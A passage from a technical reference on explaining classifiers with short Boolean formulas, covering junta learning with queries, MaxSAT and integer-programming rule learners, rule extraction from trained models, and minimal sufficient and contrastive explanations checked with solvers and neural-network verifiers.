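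This earlier work also gives lower bounds on the number of queries needed. Each query returns one bit. Naming five predicates out of 576 takes about 39 bits, and recording the output for each of their 32 settings takes another 32, so a method that always identifies the function needs at least 71 queries. Atici and Servedio give a general bound of order 2ᵏ + log n. Bshouty and Costa prove a slightly stronger one, k log n + 2ᵏ, which also applies to methods that choose inputs at random.

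Bshouty and Costa's algorithm comes close to this bound. It begins by assigning each predicate at random to one of k³ bins and giving all the predicates in a bin the same value. With k = 5 there are 125 bins, and the chance that at least two relevant predicates share a bin is at most 8%. The halving searches then work on the 125 bins instead of the full vocabulary.

The algorithm also needs fewer queries because it reuses their results. It keeps the results of one batch of random inputs and looks for two inputs that agree on every relevant bin found so far but have different outputs. A binary search over the bins where they differ must then find a new relevant bin. The algorithm finds each relevant bin only once, while the recursive search of Jha and colleagues may find the same predicate again in many branches. The algorithm then identifies the relevant predicate inside each of these bins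 with about log n further queries.

The total number of queries is of order k log n + 2ᵏ log(1/(1 − κ)) if the user wants a failure chance of at most 1/k. The main obstacle to using the algorithm for explanations is that it must be free to set many predicates at once. If a bin contains both "under 25" and "over 60", no real applicant satisfies every predicate in it.

### Learning from records without queries

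Both of Jha and colleagues' algorithms choose the inputs on which they run the model. Explaining a model from only a record of its past decisions is much harder, although the amount of data needed is not the main difficulty. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) gives a general bound on the number of random examples a learner needs, which is about 5,100 for k = 5 and 576 predicates. With that many examples, there is a 90% chance that every 5-sparse function that fits them all has a fidelity of at least 99%.

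Such a function is hard to find. There are about 5 × 10¹¹ ways to choose five predicates out of 576, and the obvious method of trying them all takes time of order nᵏ. Servedio notes that binary search with queries reduces this to time polynomial in n and 2ᵏ.

Three decades of work have improved only moderately on the obvious method. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* gives running times of about n⁰·⁷ᵏ and later n⁰·⁶ᵏ when all inputs are equally likely. Servedio knows of no algorithm faster than nᵏ when the inputs may follow any distribution. Beretta (2025), in *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions*, cites a proof that the exponent in this second case must grow in proportion to k if a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems is true.

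*Learning symmetric k-juntas in time n^o(k)* mentions two easier kinds of function, which a learner can find in polynomial time from uniformly random examples. One is parity, where each example gives a linear equation and the learner solves the equations together. The other is monotone functions, where turning a predicate from false to true never turns the output from true to false. Each relevant predicate of a monotone function is correlated with the output on its own, so the learner can test predicates one by one.

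Records of a system whose inputs change one at a time are also easier to use, because if the output changes between two successive records, the predicate that changed with it is relevant. A controller's log may have this form if it records each change separately. Kanade and Mossel show that when the inputs follow a random walk of this kind, a learner can find a k-junta in time polynomial in n and 2ᵏ, provided that the walk mixes quickly and meets two other conditions. *Agnostically Learning Juntas from Random Walks* (2008) cites a proof that, under a common cryptographic assumption, some classes of functions can be learned efficiently from random walks but not from independent, uniformly random examples.

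| What the explainer has | Method | Growth of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Lower bound for any method | k log n + 2ᵏ queries |
| Queries | Bshouty and Costa | k log n + 2ᵏ log(1/(1 − κ)) queries |
| Queries | Jha and colleagues, binary search | 2²ᵏ log(n/(1 − κ)) queries |
| Random examples, all inputs equally likely | Fastest known | time about n⁰·⁶ᵏ |
| Random examples, any distribution | Trying every set of k predicates | time about nᵏ |

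### Noisy and random outputs

All these results about queries assume that the model always gives the correct, repeatable answer. Some models do not, such as a planner that uses random numbers or a language model that samples its words. Jha and colleagues leave such models to future work.

If the model's outputs are noisy, two inputs that differ in one predicate and get different outputs no longer prove that the predicate is relevant. Suppose the output depends on no predicate in the vocabulary, but each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. Among 74 random inputs, at least two will get different outputs 52% of the time. The algorithm then repeatedly halves the difference between two such inputs, which always ends with a pair that differ in one predicate and have different recorded outputs. It reports that predicate as relevant, even though none is.

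If errors are independent between runs, repeating each query and taking the majority answer makes them rarer. With an error rate of 1%, the majority of five runs is wrong about once in 100,000 times. A search with 5,000 majority votes has about a 5% chance of containing any error, but it needs five times as many queries. Majority voting works less well for inputs on which the model gives each answer about half the time. For those inputs, the user has to decide whether to explain the most common answer or how often each answer occurs.

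Repeating a query doesn't help if the model makes the same error every time it sees the same input. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012) describes this kind of persistent noise, where whether the answer to an input is wrong is decided at random once and then stays fixed. The explainer can instead flip a predicate on many different inputs and count how often the output changes. With 1% persistent noise, flipping an irrelevant predicate changes the answer about 2% of the time. In a 5-sparse function, every relevant predicate has an influence of at least 1/16, so with the same noise, flipping it changes the answer at least about 8% of the time. A few hundred pairs of inputs can distinguish these two rates, but testing every predicate this way takes a number of queries proportional to n.

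Noise hurts an explainer more when it can't query the model. With noise, parity becomes hard to learn from random examples, and Beretta gives the running time of the fastest known method as about n⁰·⁸ᵏ when k is small compared with n. Cryptographers base codes on the difficulty of this problem.

### The handwritten-digit test

Jha and colleagues compared the running times of their two algorithms on a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier finds the nine training images closest to a new image and gives it the most common label among them. It had labelled an image of a 4 as a 9 because six of the nine closest images were 9s. The vocabulary consisted of 576 pixel blocks, each either dark or clear.

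The question was slightly different from "why did the classifier see a 9?". An altered image counted as positive if fewer than six of its neighbours were 9s, even if the classifier still called it a 9. Jha and colleagues started the search from two real images, the misread 4 and its closest 9. They then repeated the test at five levels of confidence:

| Confidence κ | Binary search, seconds | Random walk, seconds |
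|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 112 | 46 |
| 0.85 | 156 | 61 |
| 0.90 | 228 | 78 |
| 0.95 | 308 | 212 |
| 0.99 | 510 | 485 |

The walk was faster every time, almost three times as fast at 90% confidence but only 5% faster at 99%. Jha and colleagues conclude that their approach is practical for confidence levels up to 99%. They add that running the queries in parallel would make it faster.

The running times grew much more than the formulas predict. When confidence rises from 80% to 99%, the number of samples in each call of the binary search should grow by a factor of 2.9, but the search's running time grew by a factor of 4.6. The step limit for the walk should grow by a factor of 1.4, but the walk's running time grew by a factor of 10.5. One possible reason is that a longer search finds more relevant predicates, each of which leads to further searching. Jha and colleagues do not report how many predicates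 or queries each run involved, so this cannot be confirmed from their figures.

When the binary search samples at random, it makes each block dark or clear with equal probability, so the resulting images don't look like digits. A confidence level of 99% therefore describes how reliably the search detects blocks that matter in these random patterns. The search could easily miss a block that matters only in images resembling a 4 or a 9.

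## Searching for the formula

A user who knows only that income (a), debt (b) and a guarantor (c) affect the loan model cannot predict its decisions, because 218 true-or-false functions depend on exactly those three predicates. The second step of Jha and colleagues' method uses further queries to find the right one. An explainer with only past decisions must instead search for a formula that fits them and decide how many errors to accept in exchange for a shorter one.

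### Distinguishing inputs

As mentioned earlier, the second step is a loop. In each round the explainer takes two formulas, φ₁ and φ₂, that both fit every answer so far, and queries an input on which they disagree. Jha and colleagues call this a distinguishing input. It is any input that makes this formula true:

(φ₁ AND NOT φ₂) OR (φ₂ AND NOT φ₁)

The model's answer always refutes one of the two formulas. The loop ends when all the formulas that still fit are equivalent.

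Suppose the explainer considers only formulas that use a, b and c once each, joined by AND and OR, without NOT. There are eight of these, and three queries are enough to find the loan rule:

| Query | Model's decision | Formulas left |
|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt, no guarantor | approve | 6 |
| Low income, high debt, guarantor | approve | 2 |
| High income, high debt, no guarantor | refuse | 1 |

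After the second query, two formulas remain: (a AND b) OR c, and a OR b OR c. The third query distinguishes between them.

The search is this short only because the explainer ruled out most formulas in advance, and it returns a wrong formula if the true one is among those. For example, a model that computes the parity of a, b and c would refuse the first applicant, which leaves "a AND b AND c" and "(a OR b) AND c" as candidates. It would also refuse an applicant with a high income, high debt and a guarantor, so the explainer would stop after two queries and report "a AND b AND c", which agrees with the model on only 62.5% of inputs.

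Without any restriction, three predicates allow 256 functions. Each answer halves the number that fit, so the explainer needs eight queries, one for each setting of the predicates. Jha and colleagues give 2ᵏ queries as the worst case for k relevant predicates and expect a small set to be enough in most cases. But while any setting is untested, the answers fit both a formula that is true for that setting and one that is false for it. Knowing that all k predicates are relevant can save at most the last query.

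With five relevant predicates, the loop takes 32 queries, while the binary search for the support can take almost 5,000. The binary search also produces most of the formula. Each of its branches ends with some predicates fixed and a batch of identical outputs. In the earlier example with x1 OR x2, the output was true when x1 was true, true when x1 was false and x2 was true, and false when both were false. Joining the "true" branches gives x1 OR (NOT x1 AND x2), which is already a correct formula, so the loop mainly serves to check it.

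### From a truth table to a short formula

The answers for all eight settings make up the loan model's truth table. The loop searches for any formula that fits this table, and the most obvious one is long. It has one AND of three literals for each of the five settings the model accepts, which makes 15 literals where three would be enough.

A standard way to shorten such a formula is to merge ANDs that differ only in whether one predicate has a NOT. For example, "a AND b AND c" and "a AND b AND NOT c" merge into "a AND b". Repeated merging reduces the four ANDs that contain c to c alone. The explainer then picks the merged ANDs that give the shortest formula covering every accepted setting, here "a AND b" and "c".

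That last choice is hard for larger tables. Finding the shortest DNF for a truth table is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every table. Starting from a long formula instead of a table makes the problem Σ₂ᴾ-complete, as hard as Cooper and Amgoud's check for the widest sufficient conditions. This matters little for very sparse models, because a computer can work out a shortest formula for every one of the about 4.3 billion functions of five predicates. With six predicates there are 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions, too many to work through one by one.

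The shortest DNF can be longer than an equivalent formula in another form. For example, the DNF (a AND c) OR (a AND d) OR (b AND c) OR (b AND d) has eight literals, while the equivalent (a OR b) AND (c OR d) has four.

### Weighing size against errors

A file of past decisions seldom covers every setting of the predicates, and two matching records may have different labels. A formula that fits every record may be very long or may not exist. Malioutov and Meel (2018), in *MLIC*, therefore look for the formula R that minimises

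|R| + λ|E|

Here |R| is the number of literals in the formula, E is the set of records it gets wrong, and λ is the weight of one error, measured in literals. A literal is worth adding if it corrects more than 1/λ records.

Take 1,000 applicants to the loan model, of whom 4% have a guarantor. The best formula depends on λ:

| Formula | Literals | Errors | Cost, λ = 0.005 | Cost, λ = 0.02 | Cost, λ = 0.1 |
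|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuse everyone | 0 | 280 | **1.4** | 5.6 | 28 |
| a AND b | 2 | 30 | 2.15 | **2.6** | 5 |
| (a AND b) OR c | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | **3** |

Malioutov and Meel prove that raising λ never makes the best formula shorter or gives it more errors on the records. Let R₁, with E₁ errors, be the best formula for λ₁, and let R₂, with E₂ errors, be the best for a larger λ₂. Then |R₁| + λ₁E₁ ≤ |R₂| + λ₁E₂, and |R₂| + λ₂E₂ ≤ |R₁| + λ₂E₁. Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(E₂ − E₁) ≤ 0, so R₂ has no more errors than R₁. It follows by the first inequality that R₂ is at least as long as R₁.

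In the main tests, λ was 1 or 10. At either value, a literal is worth adding if it corrects two records, even in a dataset of 30,000. The main limit on formula length was therefore a separate maximum of three clauses.

### Exact solvers

There are far too many possible formulas to try one by one, so researchers translate the problem into a form that a general-purpose solver accepts. A satisfiability (SAT) solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of constraints. In MaxSAT, some constraints are hard, and the solver must satisfy them all. The others are soft, each with a weight, and the solver minimizes the total weight of those it violates.

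The program MLIC uses this to find a CNF with a fixed number of clauses:

- For every predicate and every clause of the formula, a variable records whether the predicate appears in that clause. A soft constraint of weight 1 asks for it to be absent.
- For every record, a variable marks the record as an error. A soft constraint of weight λ asks for no mark.
- For every record, a hard constraint requires the formula to give the recorded label unless the record has an error mark.

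The total weight of the violated constraints then equals |R| + λ|E|. To find a DNF instead, the user reverses all the labels, runs the same search and negates the result.

Malioutov and Meel illustrate this with two records, three predicates and a formula of two clauses. The first record has x1 and x3 true and the label 0. The second has x2 and x3 true and the label 1. The formula gets the first record right if at least one clause contains neither x1 nor x3, and the second if each clause contains x2 or x3. Putting x2 in both clauses meets both conditions, with a penalty of 2. Leaving the clauses empty makes the formula always false, which gets only the second record wrong and has a penalty of λ. The solver therefore returns the always-false formula if λ is below 2. The formula "x2" alone would be correct with one literal, but x2 is counted twice because the user asked for two clauses.

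When a MaxSAT solver finishes, it has proved that no formula of the chosen layout has a lower cost than the one it returns. On five of the nine data sets in the main comparison, including one with only 760 records, MLIC reached its limit of 2,000 seconds and returned the best formula it had found, without that proof.

Some of these unproved formulas were still very good. On 28,170 records about a technology forum, MLIC's formula had four literals and was 96.9% accurate. RIPPER, a 1995 program that adds and prunes conditions one at a time, reached 96.8% with about 57 literals. MLIC did poorly on census data, where the task was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Its formula had about 51 literals and was 75.5% accurate, which is about as good as always answering "no". RIPPER was 85.2% accurate.

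The size of the MaxSAT problem grows with the product of the numbers of records, predicates and clauses. In *IMLI*, Ghosh and Meel (2020) found that the solving time grows faster than the square of that size. Their program splits the records into parts of at most 512 and solves one small problem per part. The soft constraints for each part penalize dropping literals from the previous part's formula or adding new ones. On a radar data set, this took half a second, compared with 917 seconds for MLIC. On almost 50,000 records about Twitter, it took one minute. Accuracy on test data was 1.1 percentage points lower on average.

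This faster method no longer guarantees the best formula. Each formula is the best compromise between fitting one part of the records and staying close to the previous formula, so the last one may be far from the best for all the records. The proof about λ no longer applies either. On a Parkinson's disease data set, Ghosh and Meel saw formulas become shorter as λ rose, the opposite of what the objective should produce.

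An integer program is another way to state the same problem, using whole-number variables and linear constraints. *Explainable AI using expressive Boolean formulas* (Rosenberg, Brubaker and colleagues, 2023) uses it for rules that involve counting, to which it is well suited, such as "at least m of these literals are true". The number of chosen literals that are true must be at least m for each approved record and at most m − 1 for each refused record. Error variables switch off the constraint for records that the rule gets wrong, and the solver chooses m along with the literals. Many runs reached their one-hour limit, even with at most 3,000 records and a single operator per rule.

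A DNF with several ANDs is harder to write as an integer program, because the natural version has one variable for every possible AND. With 20 predicates there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible ANDs, since each predicate can appear, appear with a NOT or be absent. Column generation avoids listing them all. The solver starts with a few ANDs and solves a relaxed problem that allows fractions of an AND. It uses the solution to compute a weight for each record, then uses these weights to search for a new AND that would lower the objective value. The solver adds this AND and repeats the process. When no new AND would help, the relaxed objective value is a lower bound for every DNF, so the user knows how far the current formula could be from the best. Finding each new AND is itself a hard problem. Rosenberg and colleagues did not use column generation but think it could improve their results.

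In their 2023 study, Jaakkola and colleagues used answer-set programming, in which the user writes rules that define a solution and a solver finds the best one. Their program represents a formula as a sequence in which each connective follows the parts it joins, so the loan rule is "a, b, AND, c, OR". The solver picks a symbol for each position, checks that the sequence is a valid formula and computes its value for every record. It searches formulae up to a maximum length that the user sets, minimising errors first and using length only to break ties. This gives the same result as any λ above that maximum.

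This search covers formulas of any structure, so it is more general than MLIC but takes more computation. The 68 predicates in that study's loan data yield about 15 million formulas of at most six symbols, 7 billion of at most eight and 3.4 trillion of at most ten, though many are equivalent.

### Local search with counting operators

Local search doesn't prove that its formula is optimal. Rosenberg and colleagues use simulated annealing, which starts with a random formula and makes small random changes, such as adding, removing or replacing a literal, or turning an AND into "at least two of". The program always accepts a change that improves the score, which is the balanced accuracy minus λ times the formula's size. It accepts one that lowers the score with a probability that falls during the run, so that it can escape from mediocre formulas early on. Each search made 2,000 changes from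 each of 20 random starting points.

The attraction is the range of operators: AND, OR, "at least m of", "at most m of" and "exactly m of". A decision tree for "at least three of these five" needs 19 splits, but here it is one operator with five literals. For a data set on telephone customers, the program found this rule for who will leave:

at most one of: tenure above 5; contract not month-to-month; internet service not fibre optic

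A DNF for the same rule needs three ANDs with two literals each.

The program can also improve a whole part of a formula in one step. For each record, it computes the formula's output with that part set to true and then to false. If the outputs are the same, the part does not affect the result for that record. If they differ, the part should have the value that makes the output match the record's label. An integer program then searches for a replacement part that gets as many of these values right as possible. On two of three data sets, this raised the accuracy of larger formulas on the training records by several percentage points. The improvement on test records was too small to distinguish from chance.

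Of the methods here, local search handled the largest data set, which had 129,487 records on airline passengers. Its rules were about as accurate as decision trees and usually much smaller. But on three of the nine data sets, the best single-literal rule did at least as well as everything else, so the extra operators gained nothing there. Kadioglu, Zhu and colleagues released the method as an open-source library in *BoolXAI* (2025). Users can apply it to recorded labels or to another model's outputs.

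| Method | What a finished search guarantees | Largest test |
|---|---|---|
| MaxSAT, Malioutov and Meel | lowest cost for a CNF or DNF with a set number of clauses | 49,990 records, stopped at the time limit |
| MaxSAT in parts, Ghosh and Meel | lowest cost for each part only | 49,999 records in one minute |
| Integer program, Rosenberg and colleagues | lowest cost for a rule with one operator | 3,000 records, many runs stopped at one hour |
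| Answer-set program, Jaakkola and colleagues | fewest errors for any formula up to a set length | 500 training records, 68 predicates |
| Local search, Rosenberg and colleagues | nothing | 129,487 records |

### The 2023 short-formula study

An exact search can find surprisingly short formulas. Jaakkola and colleagues tested their answer-set program on loan applications, breast tumours and radar readings, cutting numeric features at the median. They split the records randomly into two halves. For each maximum formula length, the solver found the formula with the fewest errors on the first half, and they measured its error on the second. They repeated this with ten random splits.

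As the formulas grew longer, the error on the training half kept falling, while the error on the test half levelled off. From that point, extra symbols only fitted accidents in the training records. For the first split of each data set, the researchers chose a length near this point:

| Data set | Records | Predicates | Formula length | Formula's test error | Naive Bayes | Another published result |
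|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 1,000 | 68 | 6 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24, neural network |
| Breast tumours | 683 | 9 | 8 | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.032, best of several methods |
| Radar readings | 351 | 34 | 7 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.04, neural network |

Naive Bayes is a simple statistical classifier. The loan formula is the one about account balance, loan duration and managerial jobs from the start of this reference. The tumour formula predicts that a tumour is benign unless this is true:

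((clump thickness AND bare nuclei) OR epithelial cell size) AND cell shape

Each predicate means that the tumour's score for that feature is above the median. The radar formula also has four predicates, but they describe signal readings that mean little to a reader.

Jaakkola and colleagues conclude that very short formulas have surprisingly good error rates compared with other methods. The tumour result supports this best, since a formula of eight symbols classifies more than 95% of cases correctly. The loan result is weaker than it looks, because about 70% of the applications in that data set were successful. Approving everyone would therefore give an error of 0.30, only three percentage points higher than the formula's. The other methods do little better than the formula, which suggests that these records do not contain enough information to predict the outcome.

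The comparisons are also rough because the other results come from separate papers with their own test records. Sampling error alone is about four percentage points either way for the loan formula, two for the tumour formula and five for the radar formula. Only the gap between the radar formula and the neural network is clearly larger than chance would explain. The researchers also looked at the test errors when they chose the formula lengths, which makes the reported errors slightly optimistic.

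### How many records a formula needs

The study's bound on overfitting reflects an effect of chance in small groups of matching records. The best formula gives each group its most common label, and chance makes its error on those records look lower than its true error. Suppose the labels are coin flips, so that any formula has a true error of 50%. In a group of two records, the labels agree half the time, and the formula makes no error. Otherwise it gets one of the two wrong. Its average error on the records is therefore 25%.

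For k predicates and n records, the bound limits the average gap to ½√(2ᵏ/n). With 1,000 records, this limit is 4.5 percentage points for three predicates and 50.6 points for ten. The limit for ten guarantees nothing, because the best formula's true error is never above 50%. The actual gap can also be very large. If the labels are coin flips and each of the 1,000 records is equally likely to fall into any of the 1,024 groups, the best formula will seem to have an error of about 16%, although its true error is 50%.

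The bound also holds only for predicates fixed in advance, but for the loan formula the solver chose from more than 50,000 possible sets of three predicates, and it trained on only 500 records. The standard way to account for this choice is to apply Hoeffding's inequality to all 15 million formulas of at most six symbols. With 95% confidence, every formula's error on 500 records is within 14 percentage points of its true error. This is a worst case, and the test half gives a much better estimate, but it shows why limiting length helps. Allowing longer formulas adds more candidates, which makes it more likely that one will fit the records by accident.

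A much faster method also works when a few predicates are enough. Jaakkola and colleagues suggest choosing a small set of promising predicates, grouping the records that have the same values for them, counting the labels in each group, and using OR to join the groups in which at least half the labels are positive. With a fixed number of predicates, the running time grows in proportion to the number of records. The resulting formula makes the fewest possible errors for those predicates, but it is a list of full ANDs that the user still has to shorten.

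### When the labels are a model's own outputs

All the test results so far measure accuracy rather than fidelity, because the formulas predicted recorded outcomes, such as whether a tumour was benign. If the user replaces these labels with a model's outputs, the search stays the same, but the explainer gains several advantages.

The first improvement is that a deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. Real loan applicants with identical files may differ in whether they repay, which sets a lower limit on the error of any formula that predicts repayment. When a formula copies a deterministic model, its errors come only from the limit on its length and from information that its vocabulary leaves out.

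Labelling a new record also takes only a run of the model. In the tumour data set, the nine predicates have 512 possible settings. Jaakkola and colleagues note that an explainer who can query one input for each setting need not worry about overfitting, because no unseen cases remain. The 68 predicates of the loan data have about 3 × 10²⁰ settings, so the explainer still has to sample. But it can draw as many inputs as it needs, then test the finished formula on fresh ones. A thousand fresh inputs are enough to measure fidelity to within about three percentage points.

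Finally, the explainer can choose inputs on which candidate formulas disagree. Suppose two short formulas fit about equally well and disagree on 2% of inputs. Only those inputs show which formula is closer to the model, so an explainer who queries only them needs about a fiftieth as many runs as one who samples at random. This extends the loop of Jha and colleagues to formulas that are only approximately right.

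Fidelity depends on the distribution of inputs, so someone has to decide which inputs to generate. Jaakkola and colleagues argue that a formula fitted to uniformly distributed inputs should do best on average over all possible distributions. This is useful only when nothing is known about which inputs the model will receive.

### Rules extracted from trained models

Two papers from 2026 apply this kind of search to trained models. Both use evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of rule sets, combine and randomly alter the best ones, and repeat this for hundreds of generations. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) evolves rules to match small neural networks that predict breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes, and compares these rules with ones that the same program evolved from the true labels.

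On ordinary patients, the rules copied from the network were more accurate than rules learned directly from the data in seven of nine comparisons. On patients with unusually high or low measurements, who were absent from the network's training data, they were more accurate in eight of nine. The differences were at most three percentage points. The researchers think the network smooths out errors in the original labels, which makes its outputs better to learn from than the raw data.

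Asking for short rules made a much larger difference. When the program optimised only for agreement with the network, its rule sets averaged between 39 and 197 conditions, depending on the data. When it also minimised the number of conditions, they averaged between 1.5 and 14, with about the same accuracy.

Kodavanti and colleagues report accuracy but not fidelity, the share of cases on which a rule set agrees with the network. The two are equal in one version of the breast cancer test, because the network classified every ordinary test patient correctly. Accuracy and fidelity were therefore both 94.7% for the long rule sets, and the same for the short ones, which averaged 1.5 conditions.

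The researchers also tried evolving rules without patient data. They drew each feature's value at random from its range and used the network to label the resulting inputs. In the same breast cancer test, fidelity fell to 92.7%. In another version of the test, the network's accuracy was 92.5% and the rules' only 82.4%, so the network and the rules must have disagreed on at least 10% of patients. The researchers suggest that the network behaves erratically where it had little training data, and that the rules use up their few conditions copying this behaviour. They generated only as many inputs as the original data set had, although they could easily have generated more. More inputs would reduce overfitting but would not make the random inputs resemble patients.

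Fabbretti, Pasquino and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models*, measured fidelity directly. Their target was a model made of many decision trees that predicts which of 50,718 small and medium-sized Italian companies will go bankrupt within a year. One of the extracted rules predicts bankruptcy if

(retained earnings below −8% of assets AND age at least 9 AND age below 41) OR (age at least 9 AND cash flow at most 2% of assets)

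This rule has a fidelity of 0.853, and the average over all runs was 0.856. An earlier program from the same line of work reached 0.832. The rule is easy to read but could be shorter. Both halves require an age of at least 9, so moving that condition outside the OR would reduce five literals to four. The program that produced the rule cannot find this shorter version because it only builds ORs of ANDs.

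The fidelity figure is a balanced accuracy measured against the model's outputs, so a constant answer scores 0.5. This prevents a rule from scoring well just because bankruptcies are rare, but a rule can still score well despite many false alarms. Suppose the model flags 10% of companies, and the rule agrees with it on 85% of those and 85% of the rest. The rule then flags 8.5% of all companies in agreement with the model and another 13.5% that the model clears, so the model flags only 39% of the companies that the rule flags.

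## Explaining a single decision

A minimal sufficient condition lists the circumstances that settled a decision, and a contrastive explanation lists those that would have to change for the decision to be different. A loan applicant usually wants to know both.

### Sufficient conditions and smallest changes

A sufficient condition fixes the output whatever the other predicates are. It is minimal if removing any one of its literals would let the output change. In *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems*, Liu and Lorini (2022) use two common terms for minimal sufficient conditions. Any such condition is a prime implicant of the model, and one that is also true of the input in question is an abductive explanation of that decision.

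A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of predicates that could change to produce a different output. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, define "minimal" in the same way here: no smaller part of the set would be enough. For the loan model (a AND b) OR c, where a is a high income, b is low debt and c is a guarantor, five applicants get these explanations:

| Applicant | Decision | Minimal sufficient conditions | Minimal changes |
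|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt, guarantor | approve | {c} and {a, b} | {a, c} or {b, c} |
| High income, low debt, no guarantor | approve | {a, b} | {a} or {b} |
| High income, high debt, guarantor | approve | {c} | {c} |
| High income, high debt, no guarantor | refuse | {NOT b, NOT c} | {b} or {c} |
| Low income, high debt, no guarantor | refuse | {NOT a, NOT c} and {NOT b, NOT c} | {c} or {a, b} |

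The applicant in the top row has two minimal conditions. The guarantor alone, {c}, is enough, and so are high income and low debt together, {a, b}. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calls a condition "minimum" only if it has the fewest literals. Here {c} is the minimum condition, while {a, b} is only minimal.

Both conditions are correct, but an applicant given only {a, b} might think that losing the high income would mean being refused the loan. The contrastive explanations show that it would not, because a change reverses a decision only if it breaks every sufficient condition. To be refused, this applicant would have to lose the guarantor and either the high income or the low debt.

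A sufficient condition can be much longer than the smallest change that reverses the decision. Cooper and colleagues give the example of parity, where changing any one predicate reverses the output, but the only sufficient condition contains all of them. But if every decision of a model has a sufficient condition with at most k literals, then a decision can be reversed with at most k changes. For example, copying the literals of any approved applicant's condition into a refused application changes at most k predicates and makes the model approve it.

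For numeric features, the size of a change also matters. The usual method, as State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) describe it in *REASONX*, is to look for the input closest to the original that gets the desired output. Their program reasons over decision trees and lets users leave some features open. In one example, a tree classifies a cup of water as liquid if the room temperature plus the warmth from a heater is between 0 and 100 degrees. If the room is at −10 degrees and the heater's contribution is left open, the water is liquid when the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. The tree may stand in for another model, in which case the answers are only as reliable as the tree's match to that model.

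### Proving that a condition is sufficient

If the explainer can write the model in logic, a solver can prove that a condition is sufficient. The solver searches for a counterexample, which is an input that meets the condition but gets a different output. If it proves that none exists, the condition guarantees the output for every setting of the other predicates. If the explainer has added constraints to exclude impossible inputs, the guarantee covers only the settings those constraints allow.

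To find a minimal condition, the explainer starts with all of the applicant's literals, which are always sufficient together. It drops one literal and asks the solver whether the output can now change. If it can, the explainer puts the literal back. If it cannot, the literal stays out. The explainer then moves on to the next literal. For the applicant with a high income, low debt and a guarantor, the result depends on the order:

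| Order of tests | First test | Second test | Third test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | discard a | discard b | keep c | {c} |
| c, a, b | discard c | keep a | keep b | {a, b} |

One pass through the literals is enough to find a minimal condition. Freeing more predicates can only add ways for the output to change, so a literal that the explainer had to put back stays necessary. A vocabulary of 20 predicates takes 20 solver calls. Finding the smallest condition can take far more work, because one decision may have thousands of minimal conditions.

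How hard it is to compute an explanation depends on the type of model. In *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) examined nine tasks, including finding a minimal sufficient condition, listing the changes that alter a decision and identifying irrelevant features. All nine can be solved in polynomial time for decision trees, but none can for DNFs, decision lists, random forests, boosted trees or two kinds of neural network, unless P = NP.

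With a tree, the explainer can easily check whether a condition is sufficient by tracing branches. At each node that tests a fixed predicate, it follows the applicant's branch, and at every other node it follows both. The condition is sufficient if all the leaves the explainer reaches have the same output.

Explaining a refusal is just as simple with a DNF. A condition guarantees refusal if it contradicts at least one literal in every AND. Checking that a condition guarantees approval is harder, because different settings of the predicates it leaves free may satisfy different ANDs. In the formula (a AND b) OR (a AND NOT b), for example, a alone guarantees approval, although neither AND consists of a alone. With many ANDs, checking whether every setting of the free predicates satisfies at least one of them is co-NP-complete.

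These results describe the worst case for large models. A formula with five relevant predicates has only 32 settings, so a computer can check any condition by trying them all. But a condition proved for a short stand-in formula may fail for the model wherever the two disagree.

### Neural networks

For neural networks, a program called a verifier replaces the solver. The guarantee is usually weaker than in the loan example. The definition in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) lets the features outside the condition vary only within a set distance of their original values. A condition on an image therefore guarantees that the label stays the same if the other pixels change slightly, but not if they are replaced.

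Proving that an explanation is minimal takes a lot of computation. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that methods that prove minimality have trouble scaling beyond networks with tens of nonlinear units or inputs with few features. On larger networks, the verifier often runs out of time.

A small network that classifies breast tumours from nine measurements illustrates the problem. The verifier proves that the first five can vary without changing the output, and finds a counterexample when the sixth varies too. It times out on the seventh, proves that the eighth can vary along with the first five, and times out on the ninth. The standard procedure keeps the sixth, seventh and ninth measurements in the condition, although the seventh and ninth may be unnecessary.

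De Palma and colleagues put unresolved features in a separate group and let them vary in later tests. The wider range of inputs makes counterexamples easier to find. In the tumour example, the verifier now finds one each for the eighth and ninth measurements. The final condition has four measurements and marks only the seventh as unresolved. They also explained one decision of a digit classifier with about 230,000 nonlinear units. The standard condition covered much of the image, while the pixels with counterexamples covered a small part and suggested a recognisable way to alter the digit.

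Freeing many pixels at once would save time, but it is unsafe to test them separately and then free all those that pass. For example, the model still approves the applicant with a high income, low debt and a guarantor if only the income or only the guarantor can vary, but it may refuse if both can. Boumazouza and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit on how much each pixel could help a rival label. They add up the limits for a group of pixels and free the whole group if the total is too small to overturn the decision.

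They tested the method on four networks that classify handwritten digits or traffic signs. With an exact verifier for the last step, it was faster than the best earlier program on all four and found smaller conditions on three. The conditions were still long, averaging 224 and 114 of the image's 784 pixels for the two digit networks, even though the free pixels could change by only 0.05 (on what is normally a brightness scale from 0 to 1). For the traffic signs, the limit was 0.01 and the conditions averaged more than 320 pixels.

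Boumazouza and colleagues also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper kind of image network, trained on small colour photographs. These explanations are sufficient conditions for the network's decision within the allowed range, but they may include unnecessary pixels because the method relies on approximate bounds.

Verifiers still cannot handle state-of-the-art models, according to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026). That paper reduces the computation needed by restricting the type of model. An additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results, so the verifier can work on the small networks one at a time. The number of queries needed to find a minimal condition then grows only logarithmically.

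### Estimating sufficiency by sampling

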